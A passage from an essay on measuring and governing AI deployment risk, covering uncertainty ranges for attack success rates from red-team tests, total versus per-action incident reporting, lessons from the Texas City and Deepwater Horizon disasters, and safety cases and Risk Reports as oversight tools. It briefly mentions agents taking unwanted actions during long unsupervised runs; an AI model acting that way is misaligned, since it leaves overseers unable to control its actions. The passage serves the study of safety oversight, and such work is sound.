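If 2 of 200 test attacks succeed, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.1% and 3.6%. At the worked example's 20 million actions a month, that range means roughly 25 to 700 incidents, so reporting only the 200 incidents implied by the 1% rate would make the estimate seem more precise than it is.

A rule could use the top of the range to set the limit. Suppose a company may expand until it expects 100 incidents a month. At a success rate of 1%, it could allow 10 million actions, but at 3.6% it could allow only about 2.8 million. If it then ran 2,000 attacks and 20 succeeded, the top of the range would fall to about 1.5%, and the limit would rise to roughly 6.5 million. Under this rule, a company can expand further by testing more thoroughly, and it gains very little from a lucky result on a small test.

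This delays even honest developers, who have to wait for enough tests to prove that a safe system is safe. The range also accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If real attackers are more skilled than the testers, the true rate may be well above the top of the range, as Anthropic found when professional red-teamers attacked an older model.

### Reporting total risk as well as marginal risk

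In the worked example, the risk per action fell by 90% while total incidents doubled. A company that published only the fall in risk per action would be telling the truth, but it would omit the total, which matters most to everyone else. Comparisons with competitors can mislead in the same way, because a product can be safer than every rival and still cause more harm than it did last year.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover absolute risk. If the company relies partly on a comparison with competitors because industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how that comparison affected its decision. These requirements make it harder to present a relative improvement as evidence that the total risk is acceptable.

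Totals have drawbacks too. They reveal how much people use a product, which companies may want to keep from rivals. They also make a safe, popular agent look worse than a dangerous one that hardly anyone uses, so buyers still need the rate per action, though regulators have more use for the total.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

All these remedies fail if the score measures the wrong hazard. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The vapour exploded, killing 15 contractors working in or near temporary trailers close to the unit and injuring about 180 other people. The refinery had a low personal injury rate, and the US Chemical Safety Board found that relying on that rate had given a false picture of the risk of a major accident.

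Five years later, managers from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work. That evening gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people and starting an enormous oil spill. Transocean, which owned the rig, later described 2010 as its best year ever for safety, citing its overall incident statistics.

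Injury rates mostly count falls, cuts and similar accidents, which are common enough to measure every month. Explosions depend on pressure, valves and gas leaks, so a company can make its stairs safer without changing the risk of an explosion. Putting more people beside a dangerous unit raises the number who could die in an explosion, but it doesn't change the injury rate unless the unit explodes.

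Neither accident is good evidence of risk compensation. Cost-cutting and pressure to finish work are at least as plausible explanations, and nobody has shown that managers took more risk because injuries were rare. But anyone who did use the injury rate to decide how hard to run the equipment would have had no warning of an explosion. The oil industry has since adopted measures that count leaks of hazardous material, which are more common than explosions and much more closely related to their causes than injuries are.

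An AI company has to use a score that measures the kind of risk it is adding. A high refusal rate is relevant to opening a model to more of the public, because some users will ask for help with crimes. It is almost irrelevant to letting an agent run overnight with access to a company's files, where the danger may be a mistake rather than a harmful request. OpenAI observed in July 2026 that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A company therefore can't estimate the risk of a ten-hour run by simply multiplying up a score from ten-minute tasks.

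### Safety cases and Risk Reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other dangerous industries adopted it later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

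A safety case has an advantage over a score because its claim includes exposure. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers argue for safety under specified operating conditions. A case for an agent that asks before every purchase doesn't cover the same agent once it can buy things alone, so the developer has to make a new argument before removing the approval step. An attack success rate doesn't specify such limits, so a company can keep quoting it no matter what it later allows the agent to do.

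AI safety cases have not yet reached that standard. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument praised its openness but could not tell whether it had influenced the decision to deploy the model. The argument did not define severe harm or specify what would make it invalid. It also assumed that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do severe damage. The reviewers gave the counterexample of Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty trading software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. The software needed no stealth because it already had permission to trade.

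Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI developers tend to write the safety case after building the system. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout their design, and testing only confirms that safety. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. For example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, and an official review found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because of its long record.

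OpenAI wants structured safety arguments for its training runs, but it calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that AI's unpredictability makes it hard for them to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power. Westover thinks the gap is too large for companies to base their pace on such arguments today, because nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to approve. Dangerous work would then continue with the auditors' approval, which might reassure people more than a refusal rate does.

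Risk Reports have a similar scope but leave more to the company's discretion. Anthropic's must cover threats, test results, safeguards and whether the benefits justify the risk. The company must also disclose in them where its safeguards have differed from its earlier descriptions, which helps outsiders notice if safeguards weaken. But the reports are not specifically required to include the number of users or unsupervised actions, so one could meet every listed requirement without the figures needed to estimate an offset. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review is mandatory only in some cases, and reviewers may publish their comments after the decision.

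Arguments leave more room for discretion than scores do, which is a reason not to replace scores with them. Anthropic concedes that its policy allows flexibility in how it evaluates thresholds, and that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment. A company that wants to release a product can write a persuasive argument more easily than it can reduce its backtesting exceptions from 12 to four. The Basel Committee faced the same choice in 1996 and preferred a clear but imperfect rule to pure judgement, although it knew that backtesting would misjudge some models.

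Banking's experience since then supports keeping the numbers but using them differently. They could be used to withdraw permission when a score is bad, rather than to allow more exposure when it is good. A safety case for the agent in the worked example might allow 5 million unsupervised actions a month and predict about 50 incidents. If the company counted 80, or stopped counting, the case would lapse and exposure would return to its previous level until an outside reviewer accepted a new argument. The company could still predict more incidents than it expected, but it would have to publish the prediction beforehand and defend it to someone with no stake in the release.
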